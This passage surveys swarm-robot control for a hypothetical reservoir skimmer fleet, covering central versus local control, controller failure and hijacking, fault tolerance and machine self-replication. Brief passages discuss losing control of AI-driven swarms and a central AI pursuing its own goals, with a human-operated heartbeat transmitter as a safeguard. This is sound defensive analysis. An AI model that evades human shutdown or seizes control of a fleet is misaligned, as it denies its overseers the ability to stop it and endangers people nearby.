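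In the test, central control did better than the distributed version when links were unreliable. When the researchers repeatedly cut off a random 10% of the drones, the server detected the loss and reassigned their jobs. In the distributed version, jobs took 56% longer on average than under central control, and another 18% never finished. But the server kept running throughout, so the test doesn't show how either version copes with losing it. The test also used a weak distributed version, in which drones sent their neighbours no information about what they were doing. Hu and colleagues suggest that sharing this information could narrow the gap.

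Some of the same researchers then examined where the computing should take place. In *A Hardware-Software Stack for Serverless Edge Swarms*, Patterson, Pigorovsky and colleagues (2021) used 16 drones and twelve servers for ten separate jobs and two longer missions. In one mission the drones looked for 15 tennis balls on a baseball field, and in the other they counted 25 people walking about. The counting was harder because several drones might photograph the same person.

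For most jobs, the servers finished sooner than the drones' own processors, even counting the time to send the data. On average, networking was a third of the delay. Detecting other drones and predicting the weather took about the same time in either place, since they need little computing. Avoiding obstacles worked better on board, and the researchers always kept it there during missions because a long network delay could have caused a crash.

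When the drones did all the computing, several ran out of battery before they had finished counting the people. When they sent everything to the servers, the network filled up. Each drone normally took eight 2-megabyte pictures a second, or 128 megabits, so 16 drones would produce about 2 gigabits a second, more than the two wireless routers' combined nominal capacity of about 1.7 gigabits a second. Real wireless networks carry less than their nominal capacity, and at the highest picture resolution the delays stayed low only with fewer than four drones.

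The researchers' own system, HiveMind, splits the work between drones and servers. An operator describes a mission as a series of steps, each of which can run on either. Two steps allow four combinations, and ten would allow 1,024. The software discards the pointless ones and measures the speed and battery use of the rest on the real swarm, and the operator chooses one. The servers can also combine data from all the drones to retrain their recognition software.

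HiveMind, which divides the computing between the robots and the servers, performed 56% better on average than sending everything to the servers, and used less battery and bandwidth. Part of the improvement came from special chips that sped up communication and helped reduce networking from 33% of the delay to about 9%. Without these chips, dividing the work still helped, but networking delays remained high.

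The best split was different for other robots. When Patterson and colleagues moved HiveMind to 14 robotic cars, which have more power to spare than drones, the cars almost always analysed their own sensor readings. Floating skimmers don't spend energy staying in the air either, so a designer who copied the drones' split might send too much to the pump house.

### Temporary leaders

A swarm can also be centrally controlled without an off-board computer if some of the robots lead the others. Kelly, Soorati and colleagues tested this at the University of Southampton with 25 simulated robots monitoring a 100-by-100-metre square (*Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, 2024). The robots had to find and observe events that appeared at random, mostly near the middle.

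In the decentralised version, the robots wandered, told others nearby what they had seen, and headed for any event they found. In the hierarchical version, a robot that detected enough events around it stopped and became the root of a tree. Robots that came within range joined the tree, and once a minute the root moved its least useful outermost robot to a better place. In the hybrid version, a robot needed more events around it to become a root than in the hierarchical version, and otherwise behaved as in the decentralised version.

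| Version | Median wait before a robot observed an event | Messages to the human operator per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 42.1 s | 9.9 |
| Hierarchical | 34.0 s | 4.5 |
| Hybrid | 26.4 s | 3.9 |

The hierarchical robots often formed trees too early and in the wrong places, while the hybrid robots waited until they had better evidence of where the events were. When the researchers removed the root's regular reassignments, the median wait rose to 45.9 seconds, slightly longer than with no leaders.

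The abstract gives 19.2% as the hybrid's improvement over a centralised system, but in the results 19.2% is the hierarchical version's improvement over the decentralised one, and the hybrid improved on the hierarchical version by 22%. Neither figure is much of a guide to how a pump-house computer would perform, because a root has information only from its own tree, while the pump house has pictures of the whole reservoir. The simulation also ignored collisions.

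*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible hierarchy developed at IRIDIA. Every robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When two groups meet, one brain can give up its position and join the other group. Robots pass sensor information up to the brain and instructions back down, and each communicates only with the robots directly above and below it. If the brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same goals.

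The brain leaves some movements to the individual robots. In one test, it led the group in a straight line through a field of obstacles, while the ground robots steered around the obstacles themselves and then returned to formation. In another, the group came to a wall with two openings. The robots that detected the openings voted for the larger one, and the first robot to propose it became the new brain. Up to twelve real drones and ground robots completed these missions, and the researchers simulated groups of up to 250.

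This arrangement removes the off-board computer but saves no computing on the robots, because all of them run the same program and any of them may have to lead. *Hierarchical Control of Smart Particle Swarms* (Varadharajan, Dyanatkar and Beltrame, 2022) instead divides the robots into a few capable "guides", which have the mission information and can plan routes, and many simple "workers", which only keep a set distance from their neighbours and move away from guides. The guides push the workers into a shape, signal them to hold it, and herd them to their destination. They can also change the workers' settings, such as how closely they pack together. In simulation, a new setting spread through 5,000 workers in about 1.5 seconds with four guides, and in under 3.5 seconds with one.

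In practice, the workers were less simple. The physical robots measured their neighbours' positions with a tracking camera and a small computer, either a Raspberry Pi or a more powerful Nvidia board.

### Switching between central and local control

Zhou and Hunt propose a scheme in which each region of a centrally planned fleet can switch to local control separately, for example if the planner is overloaded or an enemy is tracking the radio signals.

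The rule compares the effort required under central and local control. For central control, this is the normal effort of doing the work plus a penalty for problems such as an overloaded planner. For local control, it is the effort of doing the work less efficiently plus that of later reconciling the robots' records with the planner's. The region switches only when the difference exceeds a margin, so that it doesn't keep changing back and forth.

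For example, suppose that in one bay of the reservoir central control normally costs 10, local control costs 14, and the margin is 2 in each direction. If an algae bloom overloads the planner, the skimmers in the bay switch to local control once the penalty exceeds 6, because central control then costs more than 16. They switch back only when the penalty falls below 2, because central control then costs less than 12.

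The planner can order the switch to local control because it is still in contact with the robots at that moment. Switching back may be harder. If the planner was only overloaded, it can order the switch back once it has caught up. But if the robots have lost contact or no longer trust its commands, they have to decide themselves when to switch back, using a simple sign such as a working radio link.

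Zhou and Hunt tested only the overload case, in simulation. As the workload grew, their software moved from an optimal planner to a faster approximate one and then to local rules. It moved back when the workload fell, without switching rapidly back and forth. But the test used computing times and costs from earlier benchmarks for each method, so it didn't cover what happens when only half of a moving group has switched. Zhou and Hunt list this as an open problem, along with how to weigh an overloaded computer and the risk of an enemy attack on the same scale.

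For the skimmers, the main drawback of local control would be the hardware, which each one would have to carry even if it used it only one day a year. If the skimmers can simply stop and drift, they don't need this hardware.

### Large AI models on the robots or in the cloud

Foundation models have made the choice harder, because they can interpret unfamiliar situations but need a lot of computing. In *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, a viewpoint in *Science Robotics*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) argue for running these models on the robots themselves. They say that relying on outside computers creates communication bottlenecks, and that those computers may be out of reach underwater, in mines or in space. On-board models would also keep private data on the robot.

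They propose using a model either as an operator, which interprets the robot's sensor readings and chooses among its existing functions, or as a designer, which writes new control programs. In their example, a robot photographs a loose bolt. The operator model identifies the problem and calls a bolt-handling function that the robot doesn't have. The designer model writes the missing function and sends it to the rest of the swarm, and the robots then deal with the bolt.

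This ability would be valuable after an earthquake, where nobody can predict what the robots will find, but it would also remove much of what makes a simple robot easy to control. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot writes a program during a mission, nobody can inspect it before it runs. They also acknowledge that a compromised robot might reprogram others, and that in the worst case people could lose control of the swarm. They suggest, among other precautions, limiting the models to a fixed list of commands. That would block the dangerous programs, but it would also block the useful one for the bolt unless people had already put the function on the list.

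The computing requirements are also a problem. Strobel and colleagues point to robot computers that already run language models acceptably, and suggest small models for quick reactions and larger ones for planning. A 10-watt computer would use 30 watt-hours of a skimmer's battery in a three-hour shift, or 300 kilowatt-hours across the fleet. Each model would also have to process messages from other robots, so a larger swarm could slow every robot down.

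In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that general AI agents running in the cloud, such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, may soon operate robots as they already operate software. A robot would only have to send its sensor data and accept commands, so it would need no new processor. An improvement to the cloud model would reach every connected robot at once. At present, engineers mostly install a model on each type of robot and adapt it to that type, which is slow.

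He cites recent demonstrations as evidence and calls them "tantalizing". He concedes that these agents are still far less capable than systems built for a particular robot and take a long time between commands, and that attackers might exploit the connection. He thinks engineers can probably overcome the delays and the unreliability, but doesn't say how.

Delay matters less if the agent gives only broad instructions. Suppose the agent takes three seconds per decision and every skimmer needs a new order once a minute. One agent could then handle 20 skimmers, and the fleet would need 500 agents running in parallel. But a single agent could instead decide every few minutes how many skimmers each bay should have, while an ordinary planner works out the routes and the skimmers stop for obstacles themselves. The central AI could then be very capable while the robots remained simple.

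### Kilobots and microscopic robots

Kilobots, the small shuffling robots from the lamp experiments, belong partly to each category. Zhou and Hunt use a swarm of a thousand of them as the standard example of robots that have to organise themselves because there are too many to plan for. The robots exchange messages with their neighbours and decide on board how to move, but an overhead infrared transmitter sends their program to all of them at once. If loading took a minute per robot, loading a thousand one by one would take almost 17 hours.

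Şahin's definition of a swarm allows an operator to load a shared program this way, but not to steer the robots with a lamp. The same robot can therefore belong to a self-organising swarm in one experiment and a centrally controlled one in the next, depending on its program and on what the operator does after loading it.

The other difficult case is a robot about the size of a single-celled paramecium. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues built it at the Universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan and described it in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (2025). It measures 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres and has solar cells, a temperature sensor, a processor, and electrodes that propel it by moving the surrounding liquid. The robot runs on about 100 nanowatts and uses about 60 of them for propulsion. A 10-watt computer uses 100 million times as much power.

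The robot's memory holds 32 instructions of 11 bits each and 16 data entries of 8 bits each. With four small registers, the total is 512 bits, enough to store about 64 characters of text. To save space, the designers used single instructions for complex actions, such as measuring the temperature or moving for a set number of cycles. An outside computer also stores what doesn't fit on the robot. It uses flashes of light to send a short program that sets up the electrodes, then replaces it with the program for the task.

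After that, the robot can work without further commands. In one experiment, its program compared each temperature reading with the previous one. If the water had become colder, the robot moved along an arc to search for warmer water, and if it had become warmer, the robot turned on the spot. When the researchers reversed the temperature gradient, the robot moved in the opposite direction.

Lassiter and colleagues put a computer in this robot because it simplifies the whole system, even though it makes the robot more complicated. Robots without computers often need magnetic coils or ultrasound equipment to steer them, while this one needs only a controllable light for power and programming. Delay doesn't justify the computer, because the robot moves at only 3 to 5 micrometres a second. It travels at most one micrometre in 200 milliseconds and takes more than a minute to travel its own length.

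An operator can also use the light to reprogram either the whole group or just one type of robot, because each robot responds to a general passcode and to another that it shares with robots of its type. The robots can't communicate directly with one another, but they can report a temperature by changing their movements in a pattern that a camera picks up. A central controller could pass such reports on to other robots as new instructions.

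The researchers write in the abstract that these results are a step toward robots that cost under a cent each and work together without supervision. They paid closer to a dollar per robot and estimate that mass production would lower this to a cent. They tested most of the robots one at a time, and in the experiment with two robots, each only followed its own list of movements.

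## What happens when the central controller fails or is hijacked

The less computing a robot carries, the more it depends on the central controller. If the pump-house computer crashes, all 10,000 skimmers stop receiving orders at once, and an intruder who takes it over controls them all. Designers have to plan for four events, which need different defences.

| Event | What reaches the skimmers | What unprotected skimmers do | Main defences |
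|---|---|---|---|
| The controller stops | Nothing, anywhere on the reservoir | Continue with their last order | A fail-safe state; a standby controller |
| The link is lost | Nothing, for one skimmer or one bay | Continue with their last order | A fail-safe state; new routes for the others |
| The controller sends wrong orders | Orders that look normal | Obey | Limits on board; independent checks of the plan |
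| An outsider sends orders | Forged orders, or real ones from a captured controller | Obey | Signed messages; limits on board; a separate way to stop the fleet |

A skimmer can't tell a failed controller from a broken link, because it receives nothing in either case. If only the skimmers in one bay have lost contact, the controller is still running and can steer the others around them. If the controller has stopped, a standby computer can take over. But the standby may take over by mistake when only its own connection to the controller has failed, and the fleet then has two controllers giving conflicting orders. A common remedy is to number each takeover and include that number in every order, so that robots ignore any order with a lower number than the latest one they have received.

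### Heartbeats and fail-safe states

A heartbeat is a short message that a controller sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. Each robot restarts a countdown when a heartbeat arrives and enters its fail-safe state if the countdown reaches zero.

BattleBots, a televised contest between armed, remote-controlled robots, had a simple version of this rule. Freitas and Merkle reprint its regulations, which required every robot to cut all power to its weapons and drive within one second of losing the transmitter's signal. If a robot had a remotely operated clutch between its engine and its weapon, the clutch had to disconnect automatically when the signal disappeared. Any function that worked without remote control had to start switched off, and the operator had to be able to override it. RoboGames' *Combat Robot Rules* similarly require every robot with an active weapon to have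 a radio that stops all motion when the signal is lost.

The countdown must be long enough to avoid needless stops but short enough to limit how far a robot travels after losing contact. Suppose the pump house sends five heartbeats a second and each skimmer misses one in a hundred at random. If skimmers stopped after two misses in a row, about five would stop needlessly every second. If they waited for five in a row, which takes one second, the fleet would have about one needless stop every two days. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when a boat blocks the signal, so the designers would probably allow longer. In three seconds a skimmer covers only 90 centimetres, but a fast warehouse robot can cover 6 metres.

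Robots also need a rule for restarting after they lose contact with the controller. If the pump house has sent no signal for ten minutes, the skimmers have drifted and their old routes may now cross, so they should discard those routes and wait for new ones.

Cutting the power works in BattleBots because the robots are on the ground in a closed arena. A drone that stopped its propellers at 42 metres would hit the ground about three seconds later at roughly 100 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. It has to land under its own control, preferably away from people.

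A road vehicle can stop without falling, but it may then block an ambulance. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with dark traffic lights, and Waymo suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day.

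These taxis are only partly comparable to a swarm of simple robots, because each one can drive itself. Yet even their small dependence on remote help caused a jam when thousands of requests arrived together. Robots that need the centre for every decision would all have to be able to stop at once, wherever they were, without blocking anything important.

### The Orlando drone show

Heartbeat signals don't protect against wrong orders, because a controller can keep sending the signals on time while following a bad plan. On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched a show of 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, injuring him so badly that he needed open-heart surgery.

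According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the problems began before take-off, when about five drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, connected all 500 drones about five minutes before the show, and restarted them all. They removed two drones that still had faults, and the systems on the rest showed green. But nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths, and the show's centre was misaligned.

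The final report appeared in September 2026. According to WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), the centre point in the software was about 5 metres out of place, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees. The misalignment moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators, and several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided.

A geofence, a virtual boundary that drones are not supposed to cross, should limit the harm from a bad flight plan. In Orlando, the wrong heading moved the geofence too, so it was too close to the audience. Its buffer was also 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, because the pilot had not updated a laptop after the standard changed twelve days earlier. To protect people from wrong orders, a boundary has to come from a measurement that doesn't depend on the flight plan's settings, such as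 a surveyed line along the shore.

FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy climbed to about 42 metres and hovered briefly before descending. It reached up to 106 kilometres an hour before it crossed the geofence, and its last recorded speed was about 72. A geofence, a software boundary that can make a working drone turn back, can't stop one that is already out of control.

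The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish the show. Pausing the show and recovering the drones in the air would have taken several steps, and he judged that intervening could create more danger. The remaining drones landed without further incident. Central control gave him authority over the whole fleet, but he had no quick way to make hundreds of flying drones safe.

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the pilot's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the launch site. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show. According to FOX 35, Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent verification of the show's settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. Most of these changes are meant to catch a wrong plan before it reaches the drones, which matters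 more in a centralised fleet because one wrong number can misplace every robot.

### Orders from an outsider

An outsider can try to imitate the controller or take it over. Digital signatures protect against imitation. The controller signs each order with a secret key, and the robots reject orders without a valid signature. Each order also carries a new number, so an attacker can't record "go to dock 12" and send it again the next day.

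Signatures don't help if an attacker captures the controller, because its orders then carry real signatures. A skimmer can't distinguish a captured controller from one that is sending wrong orders by accident. The remaining protections are limits that no order can override, such as a speed limit built into the skimmer's motor circuit, and any way people have to stop the fleet without the controller's help.

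An attacker may also get in through the robots. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up system of several four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Someone nearby could use it to take full control of a robot, which could then take over other vulnerable Unitree robots within radio range without further human action. The researchers described this spread as a possibility and did not report an actual outbreak.

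None of these robots can build another robot, but an attacker's control could still spread from robot to robot like an infection. If each newly captured robot captures two more, one becomes three after the first round, seven after the second and 1,023 after the ninth. A ban on self-replication limits the total to the number of robots that people have built, but it doesn't limit how many of them an attacker can control.

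The skimmers could avoid this kind of spread by ignoring all messages from one another and accepting new programs only through a cable at the dock. Many self-organising swarms need messages from neighbours to work. Their robots could still refuse to accept programs from neighbours, though a flaw in how they handle ordinary messages might let an attacker in.

### Are decentralised swarms safer?

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini argue in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems* that a swarm without a central controller has no single point whose failure affects everything, and that its tolerance of faults "comes for free". Winfield and Nembrini are more cautious in *Safety in Numbers*, noting that swarm researchers claim robustness more often than they support it with theory or experiments.

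Winfield and colleagues analysed a swarm designed to surround an object, such as a toxic hazard. In their example, 30 simulated robots stay together by radio. Each one broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its other neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If there are too few, it assumes that it is leaving the group and turns back. A robot that detects the object turns back after losing contact with any neighbour. This difference draws the swarm towards the object until the robots surround it.

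The researchers considered six faults a robot could have and five tasks the swarm had to do, which gave 30 combinations. Fifteen had no effect on the swarm, nine had minor effects and six had serious ones. Failures of the motors or the control system caused all six serious cases. A robot whose motors have failed but whose radio still works holds the swarm back, because the others still treat it as a member of the group and stay near it. A robot that fails completely does the least harm, since the others avoid it as an obstacle.

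Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the anchoring effect with ten small e-puck robots. The robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. No single robot could detect the beacon's direction, and the method needed at least five working robots. The researchers disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to get away from them, repeating each case ten times.

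| Failure | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass the same point) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s, in the six runs that succeeded |

When two of its robots had partly failed, the swarm did not reach the beacon in four of the ten runs. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

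A larger swarm takes longer to leave a failed robot behind. The swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots, and its speed falls by the same factor. The time needed is the distance divided by the speed, so it grows in proportion to the number of robots. From the test with one partly failed robot, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated this time at about 88 seconds per robot in the swarm, or 59 minutes for a swarm of 40.

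If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, between four and five of the 40 will fail during those 59 minutes. The researchers assumed that a swarm can escape if no more than a tenth of its robots have failed, or four out of 40, so their model gives this swarm only about an even chance of working. With robots that last three times as long, a swarm of 70 would have about a 90% chance. The exact numbers are uncertain because the one-tenth limit comes from tests with only ten robots, but they contradict the idea that a larger swarm is automatically more reliable.

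The result applies to work in which the robots depend on one another. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish this from parallel work, which each robot could do alone and extra robots only speed up. Skimming is mostly parallel, so a skimmer with a broken motor wouldn't hold the others back, and the pump-house cameras would show that it wasn't following orders. A self-organising swarm would need its own way to detect and isolate failed members, which the researchers compare to an immune system.

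Completely dead robots can also be more troublesome than the earlier analysis suggested. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated self-organising robots that collected items in an arena ten metres square while their motors and sensors gradually wore out. When worn robots shut down in place and new ones replaced them, the dead robots soon blocked the two-metre-wide corridors, and in some cases collection stopped completely. Dead robots also clustered in open space, because working robots spent extra time going around them and so were more likely to fail nearby.

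O'Keeffe compared this with sending worn robots back to base while they could still move. Returning to base usually collected about as much as the shutdown method, even with the best possible shutdown timing, and it saved the robots for repair. Returning to base did much worse only in one set-up, which had too few robots to keep in contact with the base. The skimmers could use the same approach for worn motors, but it wouldn't help if the controller were lost suddenly, because they would have no time to return.

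### One off-switch and one target

The features that keep a decentralised swarm going after a failure can also make it hard to stop. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that such a swarm might be difficult to control if it began behaving unexpectedly. Its robots often can't detect that they have finished a task. If robots that gather scattered objects into a pile are left running, they may eventually scatter the pile and build another elsewhere.

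Freitas and Merkle describe a similar trade-off for machines that can copy themselves. They accept that local control is more robust and adaptable, but conclude that central control is "probably preferred" for safety. Hybrid fleets face the same trade-off, because a fleet that switches to local control whenever it loses its link to the central controller, as in one version of Zhou and Hunt's scheme, will also keep operating when people cut the link on purpose.

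The skimmers shut down when they stop receiving a heartbeat signal. This is safer than relying on a "stop" command, because an attacker could block the command by jamming the radio, but jamming the heartbeat makes the fleet stop. The disadvantage is that anyone with a jammer can stop the fleet. The reservoir's owners would lose a few hours of skimming, but stopping a fleet of drones above a crowd could be dangerous.

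The off-switch also has to work when the controller is hijacked or malfunctions. If the pump-house computer sends both the orders and the heartbeats, a hijacker can keep the skimmers running until someone cuts the computer's power or the skimmers' batteries run out. The owners could instead send the heartbeats from a separate transmitter that only people can operate, and build the skimmers to move only when they receive both signals. A hijacker would then have to control both machines to keep the skimmers running. The same arrangement would help against a central AI that pursued its own goals, as long as the AI couldn't access the transmitter.

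This protection makes the fleet less reliable, because the fleet now stops when either machine is down. If each machine is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, the skimmers will be idle for about 17 hours a year instead of nine.

Dividing the fleet among several control computers would reduce what an attacker gains by capturing one. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing a given control computer in a year. With one computer, the chance of losing all 10,000 skimmers is 1%. With ten computers that each control 1,000 skimmers, the chance of losing at least one group rises to almost 10%, but losing the whole fleet becomes extremely unlikely. The expected loss is 100 skimmers a year in both cases.

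This calculation assumes the ten computers fail independently. If they all run the same software, a flaw that lets an attacker into one probably lets the attacker into all of them, and the owners then have to shut down ten machines instead of one.

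## What counts as self-replication, and what machines have achieved

No skimmer can build another, but it can be harder to say whether other machines copy themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot. This produces another working robot, but someone else has done nearly all the work. A factory that makes all its own parts except the microchips does far more of the work, yet can't finish a working copy on its own.

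### Von Neumann's machine

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann answered two old arguments that no machine can copy itself. The book was published after his death and includes lectures he gave in 1949. The first argument is that the machine would need a complete plan of itself. Since the plan is part of the machine, it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. The second is that a machine must be more complicated than whatever it makes, as a lathe is more complicated than the shafts it cuts, so each generation would be simpler than the one before.

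His imaginary machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. It consists of a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. The constructor reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the surrounding parts. The copier duplicates any description without acting on it. The controller switches the constructor and the copier on and off, ties things together and cuts them loose. The description is a chain of rigid pieces that works like a punched tape, where a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece stands for 0.

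If the description is of the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the machine copies itself in three steps:

| Step | Machines | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| The copier makes two more descriptions | 1 | 3 |
| The constructor builds a new machine and uses up one description as it reads | 2 | 2 |
| The controller ties one description to the new machine and releases it | 2 | 2, one for each machine |

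The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy. The description therefore doesn't have to describe itself. It covers only the constructor, the copier and the controller, and the copier gives the new machine its own copy of the description. Without the copier, the new machine would be complete but couldn't reproduce, because it would have no description to follow. The constructor is needed too, because the copier duplicates only the description. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, compares the design to a Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own manual, which is also made of Lego bricks.

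Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect an object, list its parts and then build a duplicate. He thought it was simpler to use a written description, which is a chain that can be easily followed from one end to the other. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so it is difficult to keep track of which ones have already been inspected.

Biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells. In the comparison Freitas and Merkle report, the constructor corresponds to the ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. The copier corresponds to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, the controller to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the description to the DNA itself.

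The description can also include extra equipment, such as a machine for making useful goods, and every copy will then have it too. If a random error changes this part of the description, later generations inherit the change. Von Neumann wanted this because he was interested in machines that could evolve, but Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine can copy itself without being able to evolve.

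Von Neumann's first design left out much of what a real machine would need. He assumed a supply of ready-made parts, and said that this had "thrown half of the problem out the window". He also put off the question of energy, and the design had no way to repair itself. Nobody built the machine or even finished designing it, and Freitas and Merkle cite an estimate that it might have needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts. Von Neumann worked out a second version in detail, as a pattern of about 200,000 squares on a grid that change by fixed rules. According to *From Idea to Reality*, no one ran a version of it on a computer until about forty years later.

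### Closure

Von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too complicated defines the problem away. The robot with the fuse is an example, because its "parts" are a fuse and an almost finished robot. Closure, the share of its own needs that a system can supply, shows how much of the real problem the system solves.

| Kind of closure | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Parts | Make and assemble every part it consists of |
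| Materials | Find and refine everything the parts consist of |
| Energy | Collect enough energy, in the right form, to build the copy |
| Information | Direct every step, and give the copy its own instructions |

The NASA study of lunar factories also distinguished between making every kind of part, making enough of them, and making them fast enough. A system can have one of these kinds of closure without the others. Suppose a factory contains 400 motors and has one machine that winds a motor a day. It can make every kind of part it needs, but a copy will take more than a year. If the winding machine wears out after 300 days and the factory has no replacement, it won't finish the copy at all.

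Freitas and Merkle argue that complete closure must be possible because the factories of the United States collectively produce more factories. Critics object that those factories need people. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy that makes all its own structure replicates itself whether people or computers control it. This use of "replicates" is consistent, but it leaves out what matters most for safety, which is that a system that stops without its workers can't spread against their wishes.

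The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making car parts and assembling cars, although those cars could not build another such complex.

Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, in *Self-replicating systems* (1980), examined how a set of machines could produce all its own parts. In Freitas and Gilbreath's retelling, all existing machines contain a limited number of kinds of part, making those parts takes fewer operations, and still fewer machines can carry them out. A finite set of machines can therefore make every part of every machine, including its own. The argument doesn't show how large this set must be, and Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum was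 unknown.

The last few per cent of closure can require more raw material than all the rest. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. Lunar soil is about 13.2% iron, and the team assumed that a factory could recover 93% of any element. If the new factory is half iron, each kilogram of it requires 0.5 / (0.132 × 0.93), or about 4 kilograms of soil. If it is also 1% carbon, each kilogram requires 0.01 / (0.000104 × 0.93), or about 103 kilograms, because the soil contains only 104 parts of carbon per million. The same soil supplies both elements, so the total is 103 kilograms. Ten kilograms would supply all the iron but only a tenth of the carbon. If every other element were as easy to get as iron, those 10 kilograms would give about 99% closure, and reaching 100% would require ten times as much soil.

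The team found the same pattern in its own estimates. For each of three possible mixes of materials, a factory would need 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to reach more than 90% closure. Complete closure would need 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to send the last 5 to 10% from Earth as vitamins.

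Microchips top most lists of "vitamins", the parts a replicator can't make and must get from outside. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Friedman, who observed that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips. They put the ratio at about 35,000 to one for a typical chip-making machine. A self-replicating factory would have to copy all that equipment to supply a tiny fraction of its own weight. Ellery has proposed avoiding chips with a replicator that 3D-prints all its parts, including electric motors and vacuum tubes for its electronics.

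### Why 99% closure isn't enough

The higher the closure, the more machinery each kilogram of imports can support. At 96% closure, people supply only 4 kilograms of every 100-kilogram machine, so each kilogram they send is enough for 25 kilograms of machinery. In general, each kilogram of imports supports 1 / (1 − C) kilograms of machinery, where C is the closure by weight. That is 10 kilograms at 90% closure and 100 kilograms at 99%. Without imports, no new machinery can be completed at any of these levels.

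Suppose 100 machines double in number every month. They can make every part of a new machine except one chip, and people have left them a stockpile of 5,000 chips. After five months there are 3,200 machines, which have used 3,100 chips. Doubling again would take another 3,200 chips, but only 1,900 are left, so the population stops at 5,100. For the first five months, it grows exactly as it would with complete closure.

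If people then deliver 1,000 chips a month, the population can grow by 1,000 a month but no longer doubles. To keep it doubling, people would have to keep doubling the deliveries too. The machines could also reuse chips from worn-out machines. Because each recycled chip only replaces a lost machine, recycling could keep the population at 5,100 for as long as the chips last but couldn't increase it.

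A percentage by weight can therefore be misleading. A machine that needs a one-gram chip in every 100-kilogram copy has 99.999% closure by weight, but it can't make a copy without the chip. A machine with only 50% closure could spread if it could find the other half everywhere, for example as scrap steel in a useful shape.

### Tools, prepared settings and the open

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler distinguished self-replicating machines from systems that are only autoproductive. A blacksmith can use a set of tools to make a second set, but the blacksmith has to provide the plan, the iron, the fuel and the work. A set of tools that could make all of its own parts may still be only autoproductive, because it needs substantial outside help.

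Some machines can do the copying themselves, but only in a setting that people have prepared, such as a table with ready-made modules at marked places and electricity in the floor. Such a machine stops when it reaches the edge of the table or runs out of modules. Von Neumann's imaginary machine also depends on a prepared setting, because it can't leave its supply of free parts.

A replicator in the open finds its own materials and energy in surroundings that no one has prepared for it. Algae in a reservoir do this using sunlight and nutrients dissolved in the water, but no machine does it yet.

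The difference between a prepared setting and the open depends partly on how common the setting is. Freitas and Merkle cite internet viruses as proof that artificial replicators can have complete information closure. Such a virus makes no hardware and needs computers that people have built and powered. But suitable computers are so common that it can spread around the world against its victims' wishes. A robot that needed only car batteries and mobile phones to copy itself would similarly benefit from other people's factories.

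The Engineer reports that Hod Lipson, a roboticist then at Cornell University, thinks of self-replication as a matter of degree. This view fits the experiments well, since they differ mainly in how much people supplied. For the safety argument, however, there is a sharp boundary between populations that can keep growing after people stop helping and those that can't.

### How fast copies multiply

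If every machine in a population makes a copy in time T and none of them break, the population doubles in each period of length T. Starting from N₀ machines, the number after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If one skimmer could copy itself every month, and all the copies did the same, there would be 1,024 skimmers after ten months and more than 10,000 after about 13. The next 10,000 would take only one more month.

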